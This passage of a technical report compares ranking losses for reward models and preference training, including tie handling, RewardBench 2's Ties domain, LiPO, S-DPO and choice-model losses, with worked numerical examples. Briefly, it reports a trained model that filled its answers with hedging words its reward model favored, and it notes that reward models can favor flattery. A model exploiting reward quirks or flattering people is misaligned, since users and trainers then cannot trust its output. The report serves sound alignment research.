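where $\bar{s}$ is the average preference score on validation data and $r_k$ is the probability of following rule $k$. Suppose $\bar{s}$ is zero, A has a rule factor of 0.80 and B has 0.99. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the products are 0.705 for A and 0.724 for B, so B wins. If both scores were 3 points lower, the products would be 0.215 and 0.118, and A would win with the same margin.

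### Rejecting every answer as an ordinary choice

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "reject all" option to every list. A completion's score is then the log odds that a judge picks it over rejecting the whole list, so a positive score means the completion is acceptable for that prompt. The standard can vary between prompts, since people tolerate small errors more readily in a poem than in a factual answer.

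They used this to improve best-of-*N* sampling, which returns an answer even if every sample is bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as *N* grew from 1 to 32. Their method samples in small batches, stops when an answer passes a threshold and can decline to answer. It cut these failures by 70% in a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a much simpler task than judging open-ended answers.

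This kind of zero point depends on how often judges reject lists, so a developer can't rebalance the data freely. According to Rho and Lee, throwing away half of the rejected lists raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, which makes some bad answers count as acceptable.

Near-duplicates also distort the zero point. Suppose raters reject an answer half the time when they see it alone, which gives it a score of 0. They should also reject a list of four paraphrases of that answer about half the time, but the softmax predicts only 20%. Fitting the 50% rate would lower each paraphrase's score to −1.39.

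### When only some of the completions tie

If a judge says that A and B are equally good and that both beat C and D, a uniform target over all four would be wrong. The same problem arises in Sparrow if a triple contains two tied completions and a distractor, because a uniform target over all three would teach the model that off-topic text is as good as a real answer.

One solution is to give A and B a target of one half each. The loss is 2.515 − 1.5 = 1.015, and it can't fall below log 2. Another is to reward their summed probability, which treats a win by either one as correct:

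$$L_{\text{sum}} = -\log(p_A + p_B) = -\log(0.598 + 0.220) = 0.201.$$

The two losses differ by exactly the tie loss from WebGPT. With $d$ for the margin between A and B,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log p_A - \tfrac{1}{2} \log p_B = -\log(p_A + p_B) + \log\left(2 \cosh \tfrac{d}{2}\right),$$

or 1.0147 = 0.2014 + 0.8133. Equal shares therefore ask for two things, that the winner comes from the tied group and that the scores within the group are equal. The summed loss asks only for the first.

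*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows, for image models, that the summed loss is a smooth version of the condition that the best preferred item beats the best of the others. The algebra is the same for completions. If B's score fell to −5.0, far below D's, the summed loss would be only 0.266, because A still beats C and D. With equal shares, the loss would be 3.767.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) compared the two forms for learning image representations, where each image has several correct matches from the same class. Averaging the logarithms, which corresponds to equal shares, performed significantly better than summing inside the logarithm.

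The summed form has been more successful in training language models directly. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) use it with the DPO score in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, where the preferred group is the responses that a reward model rates above the prompt's average. They report gains of up to 17.5% over the best earlier method in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. A language model can reach a low loss by making only one of the good answers likely, which may be acceptable for a chatbot. But this makes the summed loss a poor fit for a reward model whose labels mean that A and B are equally good. It is better suited to labels that mean the best completion is either A or B and the judge doesn't know which.

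### The Davidson–Luce model

Neither target lets the model predict how often judges will call a tie. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extended Davidson's model of tied pairs to longer lists. Every possible group of tied winners $T$ is a separate outcome, with probability

$$P(T) \propto \delta_t \exp\Big(\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in T} s_i\Big),$$

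where $t$ is the number of completions in the group and $\delta_1 = 1$. The model is a softmax over groups, in which a group's score is the average of its members' scores plus log $\delta_t$. With two completions it is Davidson's model, and with every other $\delta_t$ at zero it is the ordinary softmax.

Four completions have 15 possible outcomes, made up of four single winners, six two-way ties, four three-way ties and one four-way tie. For the answers about the sky, with every $\delta_t$ set to 1, the exponentials for these 15 outcomes add up to 37.83. A tie between A and B has probability $e^{1.5}/37.83$, or 0.118, and a loss of 2.133. A win by A alone has probability 0.195.

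Firth and colleagues show that the fitted scores depend on each item's total wins, where a two-way tie counts as half a win for each item and a three-way tie as a third of a win for each. This is a stronger justification for giving tied items equal shares. The gradient is again the predicted share minus the observed share, but the predicted share now includes expected ties.

There are 255 possible outcomes for eight completions and over a million for 20, but a developer doesn't have to list them all. For each size of tie, the sum over all groups is an elementary symmetric polynomial, which a short recursion computes in a number of steps at most proportional to the square of the list length. The tie parameters are a bigger obstacle, because each size of tie has its own and large ties may be too rare to estimate theirs well.

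### One softmax for each tied item

Zhu and Klabjan (2020), in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings*, avoid comparing tied items with each other. Each item gets its own softmax against the items with lower ratings. For the partial tie above, one softmax compares A with C and D, and another compares B with C and D. Their losses are 0.266 and 0.604. If C were also rated higher than D, a third softmax would compare those two.

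The table compares the four losses on the same label. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half each | 1.015 | 0.098 | −0.280 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Summed probability | 0.201 | −0.133 | −0.049 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Davidson–Luce, all δ = 1 | 2.133 | −0.092 | −0.249 | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| One softmax per tied item, averaged | 0.435 | −0.117 | −0.227 | 0.251 | 0.092 |

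Only the loss that gives each of the tied answers, A and B, a target of one half lowers A's score, although the judge placed A above C and D. The summed loss raises A's score more than B's, which widens the gap between two answers the judge called equal. The separate softmaxes raise B's score more, because it is closer to C's, but they don't bring the scores of A and B together once both are well above those of C and D.

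This makes separate softmaxes a cautious choice when raters use coarse grades. Two answers graded 4 out of 5 may not be equally good, and the loss doesn't require their scores to be equal. However, a list in which every answer ties has zero loss, so the model learns nothing from it. Zhu and Klabjan beat earlier methods on four public search datasets, but their models also weighted high grades more heavily and some combined several rankers, so the results don't isolate the effect of handling ties this way.

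### How current reward models treat several right answers

Many recent reward models train without tie labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. The multimodal softmax model of Yang and colleagues has no term for ties either, although 35% of its 436,000 training samples have more than two responses. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators say that neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee point out that its developers removed those samples before training.

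A model trained this way can still learn that two answers are equally good if similar answers beat each other often enough. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this happens. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, each prompt has one right answer among four. The sixth, Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

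The Ties score has two parts. The accuracy part requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. The margin part requires the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one to be larger than the spread among the right answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights as 0.6 and 0.4.

Suppose A and B are right answers to a prompt, C and D are wrong, and the scores are those of the sky example. The model passes the accuracy part because B's score of 1.0 is above C's 0.5. It fails the margin part because the gap of 0.5 between B and C is smaller than the gap of 1.0 between A and B. The model therefore gets 0.6, and doubling all the scores wouldn't change that.

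Among the leading models in mid-2025, Ties scores ranged from about 67 to 91. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the pairwise logistic loss on two sets of preference data, Tulu and Skywork. The table shows the Ties score of the best overall model for each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
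| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

So a model can do well on Ties without a special loss, and its score depends heavily on the starting model and the data. With 102 prompts, differences of a few points mean little. Malik and colleagues didn't vary the loss, so their results don't show whether a target for ties would raise these scores. Cheng and colleagues give some reason to expect that it would. They say the plain pairwise loss often leaves sizeable margins on tied pairs of videos, while the Rao–Kupper loss brings those margins close to zero.

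Ties scores were less closely related to how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers than scores in most other domains were. This is unsurprising, because picking one answer only requires a right answer to come first. The margin part of Ties also counts for less than 7% of the overall benchmark score, and some evaluations leave the domain out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses only the other 1,763 prompts because Ties doesn't fit its setup.

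### Equal answers in reinforcement learning

Small differences between equally good answers matter more in reinforcement learning, where the language model learns from every difference in score. Viswanathan and colleagues used reward models, including Skywork V1, to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

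They then measured four reward models on the Ties prompts, counting two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The models scored the right answer above the wrong one in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal scores to only 35% to 45% of pairs of equally good answers.

Their remedy works on a finished reward model. It scores each answer several times while randomly switching off a small part of the network, and uses the variation in scores to estimate the noise. It then groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. For the reward model GRM, this raised the share of equal pairs scored as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs in the right order from 97% to 83%. Grouping lowered all four models' scores on RewardBench 2's own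 formula, mainly because it often put a right and a wrong answer in the same group.

The case for grouping therefore depends on its effect in training. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models mostly on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", counted as the winner. When these pairs made up 20% of the data, a language model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and became worse at the task. A model trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy.

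They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on raw and grouped scores from the four existing reward models and compared the results on tests of mathematics and instruction following. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worse by that much. One standard deviation is a loose standard with three runs per setting, and one run with grouped scores collapsed on the harder mathematics test. Still, the results suggest that in reinforcement learning, scoring equally good answers differently can do more harm than missing some true differences.

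## LiPO: seven ranking losses on the same lists

A ranking loss can train the language model itself, as well as a separate reward model, if the score is DPO's log ratio. In LiPO (listwise preference optimization; February 2024, NAACL 2025), Liu and colleagues trained language models this way with seven losses on the same lists of completions, then compared the text the models generated. Their results therefore show how much each loss improves a language model's writing, but not how accurately its scores predict preferences, and a loss could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

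### Labels from a matrix of win probabilities

LiPO trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing dialogues from Anthropic's preference data. After learning from example texts, the model wrote eight completions for each prompt. A joint pair model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, compared the completions two at a time to produce a matrix of win probabilities. The pair model matched held-out human preferences 73.2% of the time for summaries and 69.8% for dialogue.

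A ranking loss needs one label per completion, so Liu and colleagues averaged each row of the matrix:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(i \succ j),$$

where a completion's comparison with itself counts as 0.5. The label is the chance of beating a randomly drawn member of the list. This is the Borda rule again, and any cycle among the pairs disappears in the average.

Suppose the pair model's probabilities for the four answers about the blue sky follow from their scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. A's row is 0.500, 0.731, 0.818 and 0.924, so its label is the average, 0.743. The labels for B, C and D are 0.552, 0.448 and 0.257. The four labels add up to 2, half the length of the list. The sum is always half the length if the two probabilities for each pair, such as A over B and B over A, add up to 1.

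A list of eight has 28 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the list length. Liu and colleagues mention the computation this requires as a limitation, though a developer does it only once, before training.

### Hinge, list-MLE and lambda loss

Four of the seven losses have already appeared in this report: the squared error, the pointwise sigmoid loss (the yes-or-no loss with the label as its target), the softmax listwise loss, and the pairwise logistic loss, which is DPO summed over all the pairs in a list. The softmax formula printed in the paper is missing its minus sign, as are the ones for the 2019 model and Sparrow.

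The hinge loss, which an earlier method called SLiC used, asks for a margin of at least 1 in every pair and ignores pairs that already have it:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

For the four answers, only B and C are closer than that. Their margin is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5.

List-MLE (maximum likelihood estimation) is the negative log probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. With the completions numbered from best to worst by their labels,

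$$L_{\text{MLE}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the first factor is A's probability of being the best of four, 0.598. The second is B's probability of being the best of the remaining three, 2.718/4.974 or 0.547. The third is C's probability of beating D, 0.731. The last is always 1 because only one response remains. The product is 0.239, and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, 1.432. Rafailov and colleagues had proposed this loss as a version of DPO for full rankings but had not tested it.

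The lambda loss multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight:

$$L_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left(2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right) |d_i - d_j|.$$

Here $d_i = 1/\log(1 + \tau_i)$ is a discount that shrinks toward the bottom of the list, and $\tau_i$ is completion $i$'s position when the list is sorted by the model's current scores. The weight is how much DCG, which is NDCG before dividing by the best possible total, would change if the two completions swapped places. A pair therefore counts more if its labels are far apart and if one of its completions is near the top.

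With base-2 logarithms, the weight is 0.273 for A and D, 0.155 for A and C, 0.077 for A and B, and 0.054 for B and D. The other two pairs get less than 0.014 each. The three pairs that contain A carry 86% of the total weight.

The table compares the four losses that use pairs or full rankings. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
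| Hinge | 0.500 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairwise logistic | 1.582 | −0.527 | −0.291 | 0.291 | 0.527 |
| List-MLE | 1.432 | −0.402 | −0.234 | 0.196 | 0.440 |
| Lambda | 0.098 | −0.070 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.034 |

The pairwise logistic loss and list-MLE raise both A and B, while the lambda loss raises A and slightly lowers B to keep A ahead.

### Results

Each trained model's text competed with the dataset's own text for the same prompt. One judge was the joint pair model that had produced the training labels, which Liu and colleagues call the proxy reward model. The other was PaLM 2, a large Google language model that saw a few worked examples. The table gives the win rates in percent:

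| Loss | Summaries, proxy | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| List-MLE | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| Lambda | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

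The proxy's win rates are inflated because the language model learned from the proxy's labels, and Liu and colleagues also used the proxy to pick the best checkpoint of each run. On dialogue, the lambda model's text won 92.6% of the time under the proxy and 47.9% under PaLM 2. The broad order is still the same under both judges, with the two pointwise losses and softmax far behind the other four losses.

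The differences among the top four are much smaller. In PaLM 2's evaluation of summaries, the lambda loss and the pairwise logistic loss are 1.2 points apart, and their 95% confidence intervals, which extend about one point on either side, overlap. On dialogue, the gap is 3.1 points and the intervals don't overlap.

Human raters also picked the best of three texts, one each from the lambda, pairwise logistic and list-MLE models. On summaries, they chose the lambda model's 40% of the time, pairwise logistic's 19% and list-MLE's 16%, with no preference in the rest. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the summary test with an 11-billion-parameter language model, lambda's lead over pairwise logistic shrank to two percentage points (27% against 25%), with list-MLE at 19%.

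Longer lists helped most of the losses, but only the lambda loss improved steadily as the lists grew. The label difference and the position difference in its weight both contributed, since holding either one constant gave worse results.

The last test used human rankings of three responses instead of the pair model's labels. The lambda loss won 27.1% of comparisons, pairwise logistic 25.5% and list-MLE 23.5%. With 155 test prompts, the lambda loss's lead over pairwise logistic amounts to two or three prompts, which is weak evidence that it is better.

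### Why softmax did badly

Liu and colleagues think softmax works best with sparse labels, such as one clicked search result among many ignored ones. Their own labels were dense, because all eight completions were plausible and each had a positive label. This fits RankT5's results, where softmax did best with one relevant passage per list.

The formula suggests a more specific cause. LiPO turns the labels into a target distribution by dividing each by their sum, and this makes the target very flat:

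| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.257 |
| Softmax target | 0.372 | 0.276 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Gradient | 0.226 | −0.056 | −0.091 | −0.079 |

The scores in this example match the pair model's probabilities exactly, yet the softmax loss lowers A's score and raises the other three. The loss is lowest when A leads B by 0.30 and D by 1.06, but the correct margins are 1.0 and 2.5.

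A list of eight makes this worse. If the pair model gives the better completion in every pair a probability of 1, the labels run from 0.9375 down to 0.0625 and add up to 4. The best completion then gets a target of 0.234 and the second best 0.203. The loss is minimized when their scores differ by 0.143, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.536 for a pair to which the pair model gives 1. With β at 0.05, this margin is a difference of 2.9 between the two log ratios, whereas the hinge loss for that pair reaches zero only when the difference is at least 20.

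So how dense the labels are may matter less than how they are converted into a target. A target of 0.598, 0.220, 0.133 and 0.049 is just as dense, and with it the softmax loss would be lowest at exactly the right scores. A smaller β would also have helped, because the same margin would then require a larger change in the language model. Liu and colleagues used one value of β for all seven losses.

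The comparison is also uneven because the hinge loss, the pairwise logistic loss and list-MLE use only the order of the labels. If B's label is slightly above C's, they count B as the winner, even though the pair model gives B only a 62% chance of beating C. The logistic loss and list-MLE then keep pushing the two scores apart without limit. Softmax and the two pointwise losses have a fixed target and stop pushing the scores once they reach it.

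Flat targets don't explain the whole ranking of the losses, because the pointwise sigmoid loss favors wider margins than softmax and still did worse. Pointwise losses also compare each of DPO's scores with a fixed number, so the prompt-dependent term that the log ratio leaves out no longer cancels. The squared error's targets are all positive, so it pushes the model to make every completion more likely than before, including the worst.

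### S-DPO: one right item and several wrong ones

Data with one labelled winner per list gives a fairer test of the softmax loss. Chen, Tan and colleagues used such data in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) to train a language model that recommends films, books or music. The prompt contains a user's history and a list of candidates. The winning completion is the title of the item the user chose next, and the losing completions are titles of other candidates, drawn at random.

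Chen and colleagues derive their loss, S-DPO, from the Plackett–Luce model. The label reveals only which item comes first, so they add up the probabilities of all the rankings that start with it. For the answers about the sky, six rankings start with A:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.239 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.162 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.088 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.045 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.036 |
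| A, D, C, B | 0.028 |

They add up to 0.598, which is A's softmax probability. This works for any list, because the later choices only divide A's probability among the possible orders of the others. Inserting DPO's score gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\log \sum_{j \ne w} e^{s_j - s_w}\Big).$$

This is the 2019 softmax loss in another form, since $\sigma(-\log X)$ equals $1/(1 + X)$. If A wins, $X$ is 0.673 and the probability is 1/1.673, or 0.598.

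Chen and colleagues compared S-DPO with DPO on one losing item and with DPO on three, where each losing item forms its own pair with the winner. The table shows how often the model named the right item:

| Loss | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one losing item | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO, three losing items | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO, three losing items | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

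Softmax was ahead of the split pairs on all three datasets, but by less than one point on two of them. On the third, MovieLens, the figures are multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test set of 95 cases and a lead of only three correct answers.

The saving in computation is clearer. With three losing items, S-DPO requires processing four completions per prompt, while splitting the list into pairs requires six because each pair repeats the winner. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising as the number of losing items went from 1 to 15, the largest number tested. As with RankT5's random passages, this gain in accuracy may not carry over to lists of good completions.

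### Ranked choice modeling: the single best of five

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested the same loss on ordinary instructions. They borrow choice models from the statistics of consumer choice, which give the probability that a buyer picks a product from a given assortment. They treat the prompt as the situation and the completions as the assortment. A developer can turn any choice model that depends only on the scores into a training loss by using DPO's log ratio as the score and maximizing the probability of the observed choices. With independent Gumbel errors, the loss for a single best completion is the softmax loss. If the label also names the second best, the loss adds the negative log of the next Plackett–Luce factor. For A first and B second, the loss is 0.515 + 0.604 = 1.119.

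Their other choice model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the scores. Each step down the ranking multiplies the probability of being chosen by a constant φ. With φ = 0.5, the four answers about the sky have probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, whatever their margins. An order has no gradient, so Tang and Feng smooth it, which gives

$$L = -\log \varphi \sum_{j \ne w} \sigma(s_j - s_w).$$

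Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so a badly wrong pair has little influence. If the winner's score is 4 below a loser's, the gradient of that term is 0.018 before the factor for φ, compared with 0.982 under the pairwise logistic loss. This should make the loss more tolerant of mistaken labels, but it also slows learning from the model's real large errors.

For the experiments, the model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, as win rates in percent against versions of GPT-4:

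| Loss and label | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Softmax, single best | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

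GPT-4.1 mini judged the first three columns and GPT-5 mini the last. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the single-best softmax beat DPO by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.0 on Arena-Hard. Correcting for length reduces the AlpacaEval lead to 0.1 points, so longer answers probably account for most of it. With GPT-5 mini as judge, DPO was slightly ahead. Mallows-RMJ gained as much from a single pair as softmax did from five responses, so the gains don't necessarily come from the longer list.

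These results are modest, but they weaken the argument that softmax is unsuited to lists of plausible completions. Tang and Feng's lists were as plausible as LiPO's, because the model being trained wrote all five responses. Their reward model also scored every response, but they kept only the winner's identity. Softmax then did about as well as DPO or better, whereas in LiPO it fell 13 points behind on summaries. The missing experiment would train on the same lists with both kinds of target, a single winner and graded shares.

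Tang and Feng also trained ordinary DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two responses. It scored the worst of their ranking losses above, with 38.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.0% after the length correction. Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for a single pair and 3.5 for softmax. The low scores contradict LiPO's finding that training on all the pairs from a list worked better than training on one. A likely reason is that Tang and Feng treated each pair as a separate example, which had made InstructGPT's first reward model overfit.

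Complete rankings brought no clear benefit either. With Mallows-RMJ, ranking the top two, three or four of five responses gave similar results on Arena-Hard (37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%), and ranking the top two gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise.

### Two more comparisons of the losses

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, repeated part of the LiPO comparison on mathematics. Their training set had 10,795 problems with ten solutions each, including at least one correct and one incorrect solution. ChatGPT scored every solution from −100 to 100 with a correct one as a reference. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests, which is easier to check than a judge's preference:

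| Loss | Qwen2 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 45.2% | 69.5% |
| Softmax | 49.1% | 70.4% |
| DPO, one pair per problem | 50.9% | 71.9% |
| List-MLE | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Pairwise logistic | 53.3% | 72.7% |
| Lambda | 54.4% | 73.4% |

The order is almost the same as in LiPO, and softmax with ten solutions did worse than DPO with two. But this softmax probably had flat targets too. The average score was 54, which becomes 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Liao and colleagues divided by the sum as in LiPO, a solution with a score of 95 would typically get a target of about 0.13, only a little more than the 0.10 it would get from an even split.

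The lambda loss's lead is also uncertain. The "pairwise logistic" results are nearly identical to those of a DPO variant that pairs only the best solution with each of the others, so pairwise logistic may have used nine pairs per problem instead of all 45. The lambda version also weighted some solution steps more heavily than others. Without that step weighting, its accuracy on Qwen2 was 54.0%, only 0.7 points above pairwise logistic.

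Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, trained directly on a smooth approximation of NDCG. The measure itself is unsuitable for training because it changes only when two completions swap places and is flat in between. One way to smooth it replaces a completion's position with

$$\hat\tau_j = 1 + \sum_{i \ne j} \sigma\big(\alpha (s_i - s_j)\big),$$

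which counts the completions ahead of it in fractions. With α = 1, the positions of the four answers about the sky are 1.53, 2.29, 2.71 and 3.47. With α = 25 they are almost exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4. The main method, PPA, instead smooths the sorting itself, with a matrix of each completion's probability of taking each place. A close approximation of NDCG brings back the flat stretches, and the best results came from a rougher one.

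Zhao and colleagues used eight responses per prompt, labeled by a reward model, and looked for the best β for each method. They averaged the win rates of a small Qwen2 model against its earlier self on four tests:

| Loss | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 57.1% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.1% |
| List-MLE | 58.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7% |
| Lambda | 58.8% |
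| Hinge | 59.7% |
| PPA | 60.2% |

All seven lie within about three points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lambda loss was second on AlpacaEval but last of five on both tests judged by reward models. The clear advantage Liu and colleagues found for it doesn't appear here. PPA's advantage is also small. Human raters preferred its text to DPO's in 55% of comparisons and to the lambda model's in 54%. The three matchups had 300 comparisons in total, so if each had about 100, neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

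Using only the pairs that include the best completion came within 0.6 points of using all 28 pairs (second row of the table). This may be the most useful result for preference data, because a best-of-eight label provides only those pairs.

### What happens to tied labels

LiPO's labels are averages of probabilities, so two completions almost never have the same label. Ties are common in human grades and rankings, and the pairwise losses drop tied pairs, as ranking losses for search usually do. If A and B tie for first place, the pairwise logistic loss for the four answers falls from 1.582 to 1.269. Even if the lambda loss included tied pairs, they would add nothing to it, because equal labels give a pair a weight of zero.

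List-MLE requires a complete order, so it can't leave out ties. Sorting the labels puts either A or B first, and the loss is computed as if the judge had chosen that order. The loss is 1.432 with A first and 2.094 with B first. Breaking ties at random each time pulls the two scores together, much as a half label does. If the code always keeps the original list order, the model learns to score the earlier response higher.

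One remedy, suggested by the derivation of S-DPO, is to add up the probabilities of the orders that fit the label. When A and B are tied at the top, these probabilities are 0.239 and 0.123. They sum to 0.362, which gives a loss of 1.016. Like the summed loss for partial ties, this loss doesn't require A and B to have equal scores.

Close labels cause a milder version of the same problem. Liu and colleagues compare a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Losses that use only the order treat the two lists the same. The lambda loss gives the pair of best and worst completions about one fiftieth as much weight in the second list as in the first, so the second list's nearly arbitrary order does little harm.

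### A 2026 reward model fitted to full rankings

Developers still use the Plackett–Luce likelihood to train reward models. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted one whose score is a weighted sum of 89 ratings, for behaviors such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} w_k\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

A language model rates each response on every item, and training estimates only the weights $w_k$. The score is linear in these weights, which makes the list-MLE loss convex, so training can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

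The rankings were collected in a way that closely matches the assumptions of the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. A language model read the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and picked the response that fit it best. That response was removed and the language model chose again from the rest, until all the responses were ranked. A person who ranks a whole list at once may work differently.

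Each of three language models had 800 prompts, split into four groups of 200 with lists of two, four, five and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K - 1$ choices, which gives about 3,200 choices per model for 89 weights.

For these lists, Gaebler and colleagues instructed the model to write responses with different properties, such as a refusal or a less detailed version of a harmful answer. They did this because repeated sampling often produced responses that were too similar. The variety should also reduce the distortion that near-duplicates cause in the Plackett–Luce model.

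Gaebler and colleagues compared the fitted scores with those of five existing reward models on prompts that test helpfulness against harm. For two of the three language models, the rankings agreed with the existing reward models about as closely as the reward models agreed with one another. For the third, GPT-OSS 20B, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other kinds of prompts. They warn that closer agreement isn't always better, since reward models trained on human preferences can favor flattery. They didn't fit the same weights with a pairwise loss, so the gain from using whole rankings is unknown.
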